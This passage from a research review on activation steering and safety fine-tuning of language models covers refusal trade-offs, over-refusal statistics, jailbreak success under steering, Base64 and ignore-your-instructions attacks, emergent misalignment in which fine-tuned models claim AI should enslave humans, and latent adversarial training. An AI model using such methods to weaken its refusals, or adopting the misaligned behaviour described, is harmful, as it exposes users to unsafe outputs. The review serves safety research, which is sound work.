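where the θ<sub>i</sub> are the angles between the two subspaces and *k* is the smaller number of dimensions. Two planes that share one line and are otherwise perpendicular have an overlap of 0.5. Two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space would average about 0.002. In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026), the size of the overlaps depended on the settings, but the ranking of which kinds of behaviour were most related stayed the same.

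The overlap between two steering directions only weakly predicts how steering along one will affect the behaviour tied to the other. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters along directions for seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy, and measured the effect of each on the other six. Over 1,176 measurements, the cosine similarity of two directions had a correlation of only 0.29 with the effect of steering along one on the other's behaviour. Similarity gave some indication of whether that behaviour would rise or fall, but almost none of how much.

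### Three ways to train refusal

Fine-tuning for safety also makes models less useful, and over-refusal is the more visible problem here. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B with three objectives: ordinary SFT, reasoning-augmented SFT and ORPO. Reasoning-augmented SFT adds a written explanation of why each request is safe or harmful before the answer. ORPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, as DPO does, but without a reference model.

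Both kinds of SFT used 16,000 everyday prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needs pairs of preferred and rejected responses, so it used 11,179 prompts matched to a safety dataset, apparently without the everyday ones. The researchers measured attack success on 420 prompts from StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests in plain and disguised forms, and over-refusal on the harmless prompts in XSTest.

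| Training | Llama: attack success | Llama: over-refusal | Gemma: attack success | Gemma: over-refusal | Qwen: attack success | Qwen: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base) | 65.5% | 6.0% | 72.1% | 0.4% | 33.3% | 17.2% |
| SFT | 34.3% | 59.6% | 31.0% | 36.0% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Reasoning-augmented SFT | 6.7% | 42.8% | 7.9% | 0.8% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| ORPO | 1.2% | 34.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

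All the trained models refused more harmless prompts than their base models. But among the trained Llama models, the safest one also refused the fewest harmless prompts. In all three models, ordinary SFT was less safe than both alternatives and refused more harmless prompts, which means much of its over-refusal did not make the models safer.

Reasoning-augmented Gemma seems to avoid the trade-off almost completely, with 7.9% attack success and 0.8% over-refusal. But it gave harmful answers to 38.6% of 2,000 harder jailbreaks from another set, WildJailbreak, compared with 3.4% for ORPO. Some of ORPO's strength may come from its different data, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the objective as cleanly as the researchers intended.

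### Steering the trained models

Nguyen and colleagues then steered these models further towards refusal with difference-in-means vectors. They measured attack success on 250 WildJailbreak prompts and accuracy on 200 MMLU questions from five subjects. The table gives results for the models trained with ordinary SFT. For Gemma and Qwen, they steered the five layers where the refusal direction was largest relative to the activations. For Llama, they reported only MMLU accuracy.

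| Strength | Llama: MMLU | Gemma: attack success | Gemma: MMLU | Qwen: attack success | Qwen: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 43.2% | 52.5% | 32.8% | 59.0% |
| 5 | 16.5% | 41.2% | 54.0% | 24.8% | 57.5% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 40.0% | 53.0% | 15.6% | 59.5% |
| 15 | – | 38.0% | 53.5% | 10.8% | 48.5% |
| 20 | – | 35.2% | 53.0% | 5.6% | 30.0% |

Qwen behaved much as the two theorems suggest. Raising the steering strength to 10 halved the attack success rate with no visible loss of usefulness. Above 10, further gains in safety made the model considerably less useful.

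After all three kinds of training, accuracy collapsed in Llama but stayed stable in Gemma. The researchers conclude that safety and general ability share representations in Llama and have perpendicular ones in Gemma. The difference could also arise because steering pushed Llama harder than Gemma. Raj points out that the same steering strength can be a large push in one model and a small one in another, because their activations differ in size, and therefore divides the length of the added vector by the typical length of the activation. Nguyen and colleagues compared raw strengths, and even a strength of 20 reduced attack success by only 8 points in the SFT version of Gemma.

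Gemma's reasoning-augmented version is better evidence for separate representations. Its attack success fell from 36.0% to 17.2%, while its MMLU accuracy only went from 43.0% to 42.5%. That half-point drop is well within the standard error, which is about 3.5 points for a score near 50% on 200 questions. Llama's score of zero means that it had stopped giving usable answers, whatever it still knew, because guessing on a four-option exam gets about 25%. Its scores before steering were also not far above chance, at 28.5% to 35.5%.

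Steering can also make an overcautious model refuse fewer harmless requests. Pushing Gemma's ORPO version away from refusal reduced over-refusal from 31.6% to 20.4%, and attack success rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. In Qwen's SFT version, over-refusal fell from 63.6% to 44.0%, but attack success rose from 31.2% to 39.6%.

### The proposed trilemma

Nguyen and colleagues argue that safety training should meet three conditions. Refusal should depend on many parts of the model, so that an attacker can't disable it by disabling just one of them. Steering towards safety should leave other abilities intact. And developers should be able to correct the model's safety behaviour with small local edits. None of their nine trained models met all three conditions, a result they call an alignment trilemma.

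To find which components affected refusal, the researchers replaced each component's activation on a harmful prompt with its activation on a harmless one and measured how much the model's preference for refusing changed. In Llama after SFT, one attention head had the largest effect, and it worked against refusal. In Gemma after SFT or ORPO, the effects were spread fairly evenly over the components tested. The researchers then steered single heads. In Gemma after SFT, this hardly changed attack success. In Gemma after ORPO, it was meant to reduce over-refusal but slightly raised it. In Llama, it made the model repeat the word "I" indefinitely.

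Spreading refusal across many components makes it harder to correct locally, because if each component can produce a refusal, changing one won't do much. The Gemma results fit this well.

The case for a three-way conflict is weaker. Nguyen and colleagues define separating safety from ability as keeping MMLU accuracy intact under steering. The ORPO version of Gemma met that definition, but they count it as a failure because it over-refused. They fault reasoning-augmented SFT for the resources needed to generate the reasoning, but that isn't one of the three conditions. The single-head test on Llama also looks unreliable, since the model sometimes repeated the question even at a steering strength of zero, when steering should change nothing. The ORPO version of Qwen scored 49.5% on MMLU in one set of steering runs and 57.0% in another, though both were at zero strength.

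Nine models are too few to show that the three conditions are incompatible. All had 8 to 9 billion parameters, and each steering result comes from a single run. The researchers didn't test online reinforcement learning, such as RLHF, which leading developers rely on. They also didn't try combining preference pairs with written reasoning, which might have kept the strengths of both.

### Adjusting the trade-off

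Wolf and colleagues expect fine-tuning to preserve other abilities better than steering does, because fine-tuning takes many small steps and can train several behaviours at once, while steering takes one large step in one direction. How well it does so depends on the training data. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B on 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe responses, with and without 12,000 general examples. The jailbreak column gives attack success on WildJailbreak.

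| Training | Jailbreaks | MMLU | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| All weights, safety data only | 0.05% | 9.3% | 32.6% |
| All weights, safety and general data | 15.3% | 63.4% | 42.0% |
| LoRA, safety data only | 0.45% | 53.5% | 45.6% |

An MMLU score of 9.3% is far below guessing. Mou and colleagues treat the loss as forgetting, but they also found that such models often refused harmless instructions. A model that refused exam questions could score this low even if it had forgotten nothing. Adding general data prevented the collapse but sacrificed most of the safety. In tests on Llama and Qwen, the general dataset that preserved the most ability gave the smallest safety gain.

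LoRA did best here, achieving nearly all the safety with almost no loss of usefulness. Mou and colleagues attribute this to its weight changes being largely perpendicular to the directions in which the original weights act. LoRA may also just have changed the model less. However, LoRA lowered a Mistral model's MMLU score from 56.8% to 53.4%. The comparison also doesn't directly measure over-refusal, the side effect most likely to result from training on refusals alone.

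Developers can impose a similar separation during training. The method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) computes gradients on small datasets for skills such as reasoning and coding, then removes the part of each safety update that lies along those gradients. If the step is small enough, the remaining update doesn't change the losses on those datasets. The gradients change during training, so the method recomputes them at intervals.

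With steering, the developer can keep the same vector and look for the highest strength that keeps the damage acceptable. Raj did this for 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction (more of the behaviour or less), allowing a loss of up to 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on any of three exams. With a limit of 1 point, the best choice in 32 cases was not to steer. Only 9 of the other 24 settings kept both their effect and their exam scores on new questions, although the strict statistical test may explain some of the failures. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 settings kept both.

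A limit like this protects only the abilities the developer measures. At the settings chosen for a 3-point limit, accuracy on school maths, which wasn't among the three exams, fell by an average of 10.2 points. That test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 cases. The safety effect also didn't always extend beyond the multiple-choice questions Raj had used to choose the settings. When the models wrote free responses, steering towards refusal didn't make them refuse more.

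Steering can also vary from one request to the next. Like CAST and DSAS, *ALTSTEER* (2026) uses a gate to leave most harmless requests unsteered. It has separate strengths for refusing and for suggesting a safe alternative, and raising the refusal strength generally produces more refusals. Changing the balance of safety and usefulness in a fine-tuned model usually requires retraining with different data or a different objective, unless the fine-tuning is stored as a LoRA that the developer can scale.

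## How either method can weaken safety by accident

Developers can make a model less safe while trying to change something else, such as its tone or answer format. Avoiding this requires specificity, which means changing the target behaviour and nothing else. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) divides specificity into three parts.

Suppose a model wrongly refuses to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, and a developer steers it towards answering. General specificity means the model still writes fluently and does maths as well as before. Control specificity means it keeps related behaviour, so it still refuses to explain how to make a bomb. Robust specificity means it also refuses when someone uses a jailbreak to disguise the bomb request.

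Most of the results below come from changes made for harmless purposes, though people can also use fine-tuning or steering to remove a model's safeguards on purpose.

### Steering to reduce over-refusal

Goyal and Daumé tested five steering methods on four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each method on 256 examples, including harmful requests paired with refusals, so that steering would not change those refusals. They chose the steering strength that best separated harmless requests from harmful ones. For the jailbreak test, they combined 25 jailbreak prompts with 100 harmful requests.

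The table shows results before and after difference-in-means steering. The safety scores come from a classifier, and 100% means it labeled no response harmful.

| Model | Harmless requests answered | MMLU | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% → 92% | 55% → 48% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84% → 94% | 62% → 59% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
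| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% → 100% | 49% → 50% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63% → 81% | 29% → 29% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

A developer who tested only plain harmful requests would have seen little wrong with most of these models. Yet all four became clearly less safe against jailbreaks, and the safety score of the largest halved. (The MMLU drop in that model was not statistically significant.)

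One of the five methods makes the steering vector perpendicular to a direction for refusing harmful requests. It did less damage than difference in means, lowering the jailbreak scores by 9 to 25 points, compared with 15 to 28.

Jailbreaks disguise harmful requests as harmless ones, and in the Qwen model their activations lay close to those of harmless requests. Steering the model to answer more harmless requests could therefore make it answer jailbreaks too. The evidence for this explanation is a two-dimensional plot of one layer, so it is only suggestive. Adding jailbreaks to the examples might help, but Goyal and Daumé warn that it may not protect against new jailbreaks.

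### Harmless aims and random directions

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Steering Externalities* that steering a model to answer in JSON, a structured format for data, also weakened its refusals, even though formatting, unlike reducing over-refusal, has no obvious connection to safety. They computed the JSON vector from 400 requests with and without an instruction to use JSON. They computed a second vector, for compliance, from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a refusal and a helpful reply.

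Both vectors worked as intended, with the share of valid JSON rising by 6 to 13 percentage points and the models refusing fewer harmless requests. But the models also refused fewer harmful requests. Xiong and colleagues measured this with two judges, a small classifier and a language model.

| Model | Judge | No steering | JSON steering | Compliance steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Classifier | 85% | 75% | 79% |
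| Llama 2 7B | Language model | 90% | 86% | 83% |
| Llama 3 8B | Classifier | 25% | 23% | 11% |
| Llama 3 8B | Language model | 86% | 83% | 30% |
| Gemma 7B | Classifier | 85% | 70% | 53% |
| Gemma 7B | Language model | 90% | 85% | 68% |

Refusals fell every time, whichever judge scored the responses, but the size of the drop varied by judge. Even without steering, Llama 3 refused either a quarter of the harmful requests or most of them, depending on the judge. By the language-model judge's scores, JSON steering reduced refusals by only 3 to 5 points.

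In a separate test with 400 HarmBench requests, JSON steering raised the share that got harmful answers from 0% to 11.5% for Llama 2, and compliance steering raised it from 2% to 38.5% for Llama 3. Steering also made jailbreaks more effective. Against Llama 2, one automated jailbreak worked 77% of the time without steering, 89% with JSON steering and 95% with compliance steering.

Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the models' predictions most at the first few tokens of a response. Qi and colleagues showed that safety training also has most of its effect on those tokens. A steering vector that favours a helpful or structured opening therefore makes a refusal such as "I cannot" less likely.

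To remedy this loss of safety, Xiong and colleagues computed the compliance vector from a mixture of 50 harmless instructions with helpful replies and 50 harmful requests with refusals. In Llama 3, this cut attack success from 36% to 5%, close to the 4% without steering. With the automated jailbreak, attack success fell from 93% to 76%, compared with 73% without steering. The model still refused only 1% of harmless requests. The fix takes little effort, but they tried it on only one model. Goyal and Daumé included similar examples and still saw large losses in safety against jailbreaks.

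Activation steering can weaken refusal even when the vector is meaningless. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) steered models from several families in random directions. In their first preprint, compliance with harmful requests rose from 0% to between 2% and 27%; the ICLR 2026 version gives a range of 1% to 13%. Directions for harmless sparse-autoencoder features had a comparable effect. *Rogue Scalpel*, a post about the work, gives "brand identity" and "Portugal" as examples of such features.

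Compliance with harmful requests started at 0%, so random steering could not lower it. In a model that already answered some harmful requests, random steering might also turn some answers into refusals. The result therefore shows that refusal is fragile, but not that random steering generally makes models more likely to comply.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

One proposed cause is that steering vectors overlap with the refusal direction, which is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. If both vectors have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.3, each unit of steering strength lowers the activation's projection on the refusal direction by 0.3.

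In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested how steering affects safety in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used vectors for behaviours such as sycophancy and openness, none of which was explicitly about refusal. The success rate of attacks rose by up to 57 points or fell by up to 50, depending on the behaviour. The changes were usually below 15 points on plain harmful requests and much larger with simple jailbreaks.

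In five of the models, a steering vector's effect on one jailbreak's success correlated strongly with the vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction. The correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95, so vectors that pointed away from refusal made the jailbreak more successful. The 3-billion-parameter model showed no such relationship. Among the Qwen models, the same overlap with the refusal direction had a greater effect in larger models.

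To test whether the overlap was the cause, Li and colleagues projected the refusal direction out of each vector before steering. This reduced the average change in attack success by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model, whereas it should have removed nearly all of the change if overlap were the whole explanation. They suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction, or that later layers put back some of what the projection removed.

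*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) found no positive correlation between a vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction and its effect on refusal. Its tests covered many more behaviours and used ordinary and borderline requests instead of jailbreaks, which may explain the disagreement. Either way, low cosine similarity is not good evidence that a vector is safe.

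### Side effects across many behaviours

Refusal is only one of the behaviours that steering can disturb. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, applied five steering methods to three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They steered towards answering harmful requests, fewer hallucinations (made-up or unsupported statements) or less bias, and measured the effects on 17 datasets. Their measure of side effects, entanglement, is

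$$\text{entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\text{steered score}_i - \text{original score}_i)^2},$$

taken over the *n* datasets outside the target area. If one score rises by 6 points and another falls by 8, entanglement is about 7, while the plain average change would be only −1. This stops opposite changes from cancelling out, but it also counts improvements as side effects.

The ICML 2026 version of *SteeringSafety* reports that steering models to answer harmful requests lowered scores for commonsense morality by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political views by up to 21% to the right in one model and 19% to the left in another. Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and needlessly prolonging a conversation, were among the most affected, with one score falling by 76% in the worst case. Reasoning hardly changed, with entanglement (a measure of side effects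 on untargeted behaviours) below 2%.

Conditional steering, which acts only on requests that resemble the target, reduced some of these effects. It was as effective on harmful requests as the strongest unconditional steering, with much less entanglement. It worked poorly against bias, probably because the test questions resembled the ordinary prompts used to set the condition, so steering switched on too often. In Llama 3.1 8B, conditional steering against one kind of hallucination still made the model more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests. A condition can prevent side effects on requests it leaves unsteered, but it doesn't make the vector more specific.

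Another remedy is to train the model to tolerate steering. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B to keep its steered and unsteered predictions similar on harmless requests, measured by KL divergence. Steering the fine-tuned model towards safety then prevented 44% of the jailbreaks that worked on the original model, and left it almost as helpful on harmless requests. However, this method requires a training run, and it protects only behaviour on requests like those in the training data.

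### Forecasting side effects

Ong and colleagues tried to predict steering's side effects without running the steered model. They first measured the side effects in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, using a list of 67 behaviours. In each model, difference-in-means vectors reliably changed the intended behaviour for 47 to 52 of the 67. They steered with each vector at several strengths, all low enough to avoid degenerate text, and a judge model scored the responses for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4.

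A typical vector had 22 to 33 statistically significant side effects. Their median size was 0.20 to 0.25 points, and the largest exceeded one point. Random directions changed the scores by about 0.007. The larger effects in *The Rogue Scalpel* may come from its different prompts and steering strengths.

About 64% of the variation in side effects followed a single pattern, in which steering made responses either longer and more thorough or shorter and plainer. But the side effects between two traits often depended on which one was steered. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine between two vectors is the same in either order, so it can't predict both results. It explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects.

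The forecasting method instead uses separate vectors for steering towards a behaviour and for detecting it. The predicted effect of steering towards behaviour *i* on behaviour *j* is

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = r_j \cdot (W v_i),$$

where *v<sub>i</sub>* is the steering vector, *W* is a matrix that estimates how a change at the steered layer will look a few layers later, and *r<sub>j</sub>* is a linear probe that detects behaviour *j* there. Ong and colleagues fitted *W* and the probes to about 1,300 to 2,000 unsteered responses per model. Measuring the side effects directly took about 128,000 steered ones.

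An invented example shows how the method can predict opposite effects. Suppose *W* changes nothing, the steering vectors are *v<sub>A</sub>* = (1, 0) and *v<sub>B</sub>* = (0, 1), which have a cosine of zero, and the probes are *r<sub>A</sub>* = (1, −0.5) and *r<sub>B</sub>* = (0.5, 1). Steering towards A then raises B by 0.5, while steering towards B lowers A by 0.5.

For the tenth of side effects that the method predicted to be largest, 68% to 78% of its predictions about whether the behaviour would increase or decrease were correct, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The method was worse at predicting size. Knowing only which behaviours tend to change under any steering was a more accurate way to identify the largest effects. A developer could use these forecasts to choose what to test first, but they aren't accurate enough to replace the tests.

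### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Fine-tuning can weaken safety even when the training data contain nothing harmful. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which, within five training steps on standard instruction data, Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo became much less likely to refuse adversarial prompts. As few as 100 harmless examples could be enough to have this effect.

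A natural remedy is to leave out examples whose training steps work against safety. If *g* is the gradient for a harmless example and *g*<sub>safe</sub> is the gradient for safety data, one small step changes the loss on the safety data by about

$$-\eta\, g \cdot g_{\text{safe}}.$$

The safety loss therefore rises when the two gradients point in opposing directions. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) tests this idea by fine-tuning all the weights on the 100 harmless examples for which the gradients conflict least. Attacks consistently succeeded less often than after fine-tuning on 100 random examples, but still more than 52% of the time for every kind of safety training tested. This may be because the formula describes a single small step, and both gradients change as the weights move.

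Chance alone probably can't explain the damage. Suppose safety in a model with 7 billion weights depended on 1,000 directions in the space of possible weight changes. On average, only one seven-millionth of a random change's squared length would lie along those directions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* argues from a similar comparison that the loss is systematic. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several proposed causes. Safety may depend on the first few tokens and on a small share of the weights, or further training may pull the model back towards its behaviour before safety training.

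Penalties such as the one in PACT address the first of these causes by keeping the opening tokens close to the original model's. Filtering harmful content out of the data does not help when the data contains none.

Training a model to refuse can also weaken safety. Xiong and colleagues cite Razin and others, who found that DPO can lower the probability of both responses in a preference pair. In the worst cases, the lost probability went to responses with the opposite meaning, which made the model less likely to refuse.

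The 52% figure is higher than the rates that Xiong and colleagues found for steering without jailbreaks, but the tests and models differ, so the comparison doesn't show that fine-tuning is more dangerous. But the damage from full fine-tuning is harder to contain, because a developer can't switch the fine-tuning off for individual requests.

### Emergent misalignment

Training on a narrow task can also change behaviour far outside that task. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write insecure code. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by producing claims that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It differs from a loss of refusal because the model may respond badly even to harmless questions.

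*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt by Schreiber and Goldstein, who found emergent misalignment consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, mainly at the largest sizes.

Fine-tuning may cause misalignment even when the training data isn't malicious. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in misalignment research, describes fine-tuning models on unusual but harmless preferences. The models answered eight open-ended questions 150 times each, and a judge model scored the answers. It rated 54 of 918 coherent answers misaligned (5.9%) after training on aesthetic preferences, and 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) after training on scatological ones. An earlier experiment with deliberately misaligned code had found 4.0%. Unusual data may be enough to cause misalignment, or the judge may be rating answers misaligned when they are merely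 strange or crude.

Better controls would help separate these possibilities. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour, whereas earlier work usually combined everything into one rate. The benchmark pairs each dataset meant to cause misalignment with a similar harmless one, and measures refusal, coherence and ability separately.

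Researchers disagree about why misalignment spreads beyond the narrow training task. Some think that narrow training strengthens a misaligned persona already present in the model. Others point to the intent that the training examples imply, or to the training process itself. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, 2026) found that a model's activations on test questions before narrow fine-tuning could be used to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. This suggests that the spread depends partly on how the model already represents the questions, which is compatible with a persona but doesn't prove that one exists.

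Steering can reproduce at least part of the effect. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) took the average change that training on insecure code made to a model's activations and used it as a steering vector. Adding this vector to the original Qwen 3.5 27B increased harmful answers in all 16 categories of two sets of harmful requests. Vectors from training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also increased harmful answers.

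Cao, Lou and colleagues conclude that steering causes more severe misalignment than the fine-tuning its vectors came from. Steering gave a higher overall rate of misaligned answers, with less irrelevant code in them, but it had the higher rate in only about half of the categories. The test requests were themselves harmful, so the results may reflect a loss of refusal more than broader misalignment. Because the vectors came from fine-tuned models, the experiment provides little evidence about vectors made from ordinary contrasting examples.

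### Steering during fine-tuning

Steering can also help prevent unwanted changes from fine-tuning. In *Persona vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) studied training data that made Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B more malicious, more sycophantic or more likely to make things up. As each trait increased, the models' activations shifted along the steering vector for that trait.

Preventative steering adds the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. This reduces the pressure on the weights to produce the trait themselves. Suppose fitting the training data requires a shift of 5 along the trait's direction. Without steering, the weights learn to produce the whole shift. If steering supplies 4, the weights need to learn only 1, and only that 1 remains when the developer removes the vector.

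The developer could instead fine-tune normally and then subtract 4 by steering the finished model. The shift along the trait's direction would again be 1, but the model would need steering whenever it ran. Chen and colleagues found that both approaches reduced the traits. Strong steering after fine-tuning lowered MMLU scores, while preventative steering preserved them better.

Preventative steering requires the developer to know which trait to expect, which is difficult when the training data look harmless. A related method, inoculation prompting, replaces the vector with an instruction to show the trait during training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites tests of this method, on behaviours other than emergent misalignment, in which 2 of 6 models became more likely to show the unwanted behaviour when asked for it. It also cites a study in which three mitigations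 lowered the overall rate of misalignment but left some in particular contexts, which could be harmless prompts. Stopping the training early removed the misalignment in one model and only hid it in another.

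## Whether the effect holds under new inputs, pressure and retraining

A behaviour can be robust to one change and not to another, so calling a method "robust" means little without naming the change. Suppose a developer makes a customer-service model give short answers, and it does so in testing. It may still give long answers to ordinary questions that the test left out, to customers who write in Korean or in a format the developer never tried, or to customers who insist on them. The long answers may also come back if the developer later fine-tunes the model on a new product catalogue.

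### Inputs that move the wrong way

Early steering papers mostly reported average effects, but Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) looked at individual inputs in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They made difference-in-means vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions and measured the gap between the model's scores for the target answer and the other answer. Steering should widen this gap, but in several sets it narrowed the gap for almost half of the questions.

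Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found the same problem in 36 sets of questions with the chat version of Llama 2 7B. The gap narrowed for about a third of all questions, ranging from 3% to 50% in individual sets. A narrower gap doesn't always change the answer, so a smaller share of answers probably became worse.

A steering vector is an average over inputs, but the direction that favours the target answer may differ from one question to the next because the layers after the steered one are non-linear. In this invented example, activations have two dimensions, and steering changes each question's gap by the dot product of the steering vector with that question's activation difference.

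| Question | Activation difference | Cosine with steering vector | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 0) | 1.00 | 8 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 0.95 | 6 |
| 3 | (3, −1) | 0.95 | 6 |
| 4 | (−2, 0) | −1.00 | −4 |
| Average | (2, 0) | 0.47 | 4 |

The steering vector is the average difference, (2, 0). It widens the gap by 4 on average but narrows it for question 4, and a higher strength would make both effects larger.

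Braun and colleagues calculated the same cosines for real questions. Where the differences pointed more nearly in the same direction as the steering vector, steering had a larger effect and moved fewer questions the wrong way. It also worked better where the two groups of activations overlapped less along the vector. Bas and Novak found that the distance between the two groups did not predict success. Their result may differ because distance alone does not reflect how widely each group is spread, although the two teams also used different models and tests.

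A developer can check this agreement before steering anything, because the check needs only the activations used to compute the vector. Collecting more examples is less likely to help. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, about 150 pairs gave nearly the same vector as 500 for most behaviours. More data gives a better estimate of the average, but the average may still be wrong for some inputs. Changing the wording of the examples didn't help much either. Braun and colleagues tried seven formats, which often produced vectors pointing in quite different directions, but none clearly worked best.

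Tan and colleagues traced some of the variation to the answer format. Some vectors worked better when the target answer was "A", others when it was "B", and many worked better for "Yes" than for "No". Balancing the letters and words in the training examples didn't solve the problem. Both teams tested only multiple-choice questions, where a vector can easily become biased toward a letter.

### New kinds of input

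Tan and colleagues also tested whether vectors still worked when they added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the target behaviour, either in the system prompt or in the user's message. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts usually worked well on the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama 2 7B and 0.69 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. But the effect was weaker on average, and it tended to carry over less well when the new prompt had already changed the unsteered model's behaviour, which is a drawback for a method meant to make models do things they normally don't.

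Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *FaithSteer-BENCH*. They chose one steering strength for each method on separate data and then kept it fixed, as a developer would have to in a released product. The next table gives the refusal results for difference-in-means steering, measured as the average probability of the target answer. The last three columns show the steered model's results when the researchers gave it a role to play, put the question in a different template, or encoded the question in Base64, which writes data as letters and digits.

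| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Role added | New template | Base64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

Roles and templates made little difference to refusal in most of these models, and sometimes strengthened it. They weakened the effect more when the goal was to reduce hallucination. Adding a role lowered Llama 2 7B's score from 0.83 to 0.68 with another steering method, ITI.

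Encoding the questions in Base64 brought every model's score close to 0.5, the score for guessing between two answers. Ding and colleagues treat this as evidence that steering is brittle, but small models may be unable to read Base64. Their robustness measure divides the steered score on the changed prompt by the steered score on the original prompt, so it can't separate the two explanations. Comparing the steered and unsteered models on the same encoded questions could help separate them.

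The measure also favors weak steering. Ding and colleagues tested two methods of steering refusal on four models, and only difference-in-means steering of Gemma passed the robustness test. Its worst score was 0.48, lower than Llama 2 7B's 0.51, but it passed because it had started at only 0.58 and so kept 83% of its score. None of the eight combinations of method and model passed the separate test of whether steering controlled refusal well on the original prompts. All of these models are from 2023 or 2024, and the researchers didn't test input-dependent methods such as PSR.

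Fine-tuning can also lose some of its effect on new inputs, as it did when Yang and colleagues tested it in other languages.

### Users who argue back

A user can contradict a developer's prompt, but the model adds a steering vector whatever the user types. Wu and colleagues tested whether this makes steering harder to override. They trained vectors with RePS to make models express a concept, then applied them in reverse to suppress it.

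When users didn't try to get around the restriction, a written instruction to avoid the concept worked better than steering in every Gemma model tested, from 2 to 27 billion parameters. Steering worked better than prompting in a second test, which used 20 simple rules about the form of the response and had users tell the model to ignore its instructions. On the largest model, steering scored 0.73 out of 2, compared with 0.28 for an instruction placed before the user's message and 0.14 for one placed after it. Larger models were more likely to abandon their instructions when users told them to, probably because they are better at following whatever the user says.

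In another attack, the user's message contained many examples of the model breaking the rule. An instruction placed after this message worked about as well as steering, but one placed before it worked much worse. However, placing the instruction last made the model more likely to reveal it.

These results don't show how a trained restriction would compare, because they cover rules such as a required format, and Wu and colleagues did not fully test LoRA for suppression. Most of the evidence on trained restrictions comes from studies of refusal. Ordinary safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a response, so an attacker who can supply those tokens can often get past it.

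### Training against steered activations

Developers can also use steering during training to make refusal harder to get around. In latent adversarial training (LAT), an attacker's algorithm steers the model towards harmful answers while fine-tuning teaches the model to refuse anyway. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used two alternating steps. For a harmful request *x*, the first step finds the change δ to the activations, up to a maximum length ε, that makes a given harmful answer most likely:

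$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \epsilon}\, \log p_\theta(y_{\text{harmful}} \mid x,\, h + \delta).$$

The second step keeps δ* in place and adjusts the weights θ to make a refusal more likely:

$$\min_\theta\; -\log p_\theta(y_{\text{refusal}} \mid x,\, h + \delta^{*}).$$

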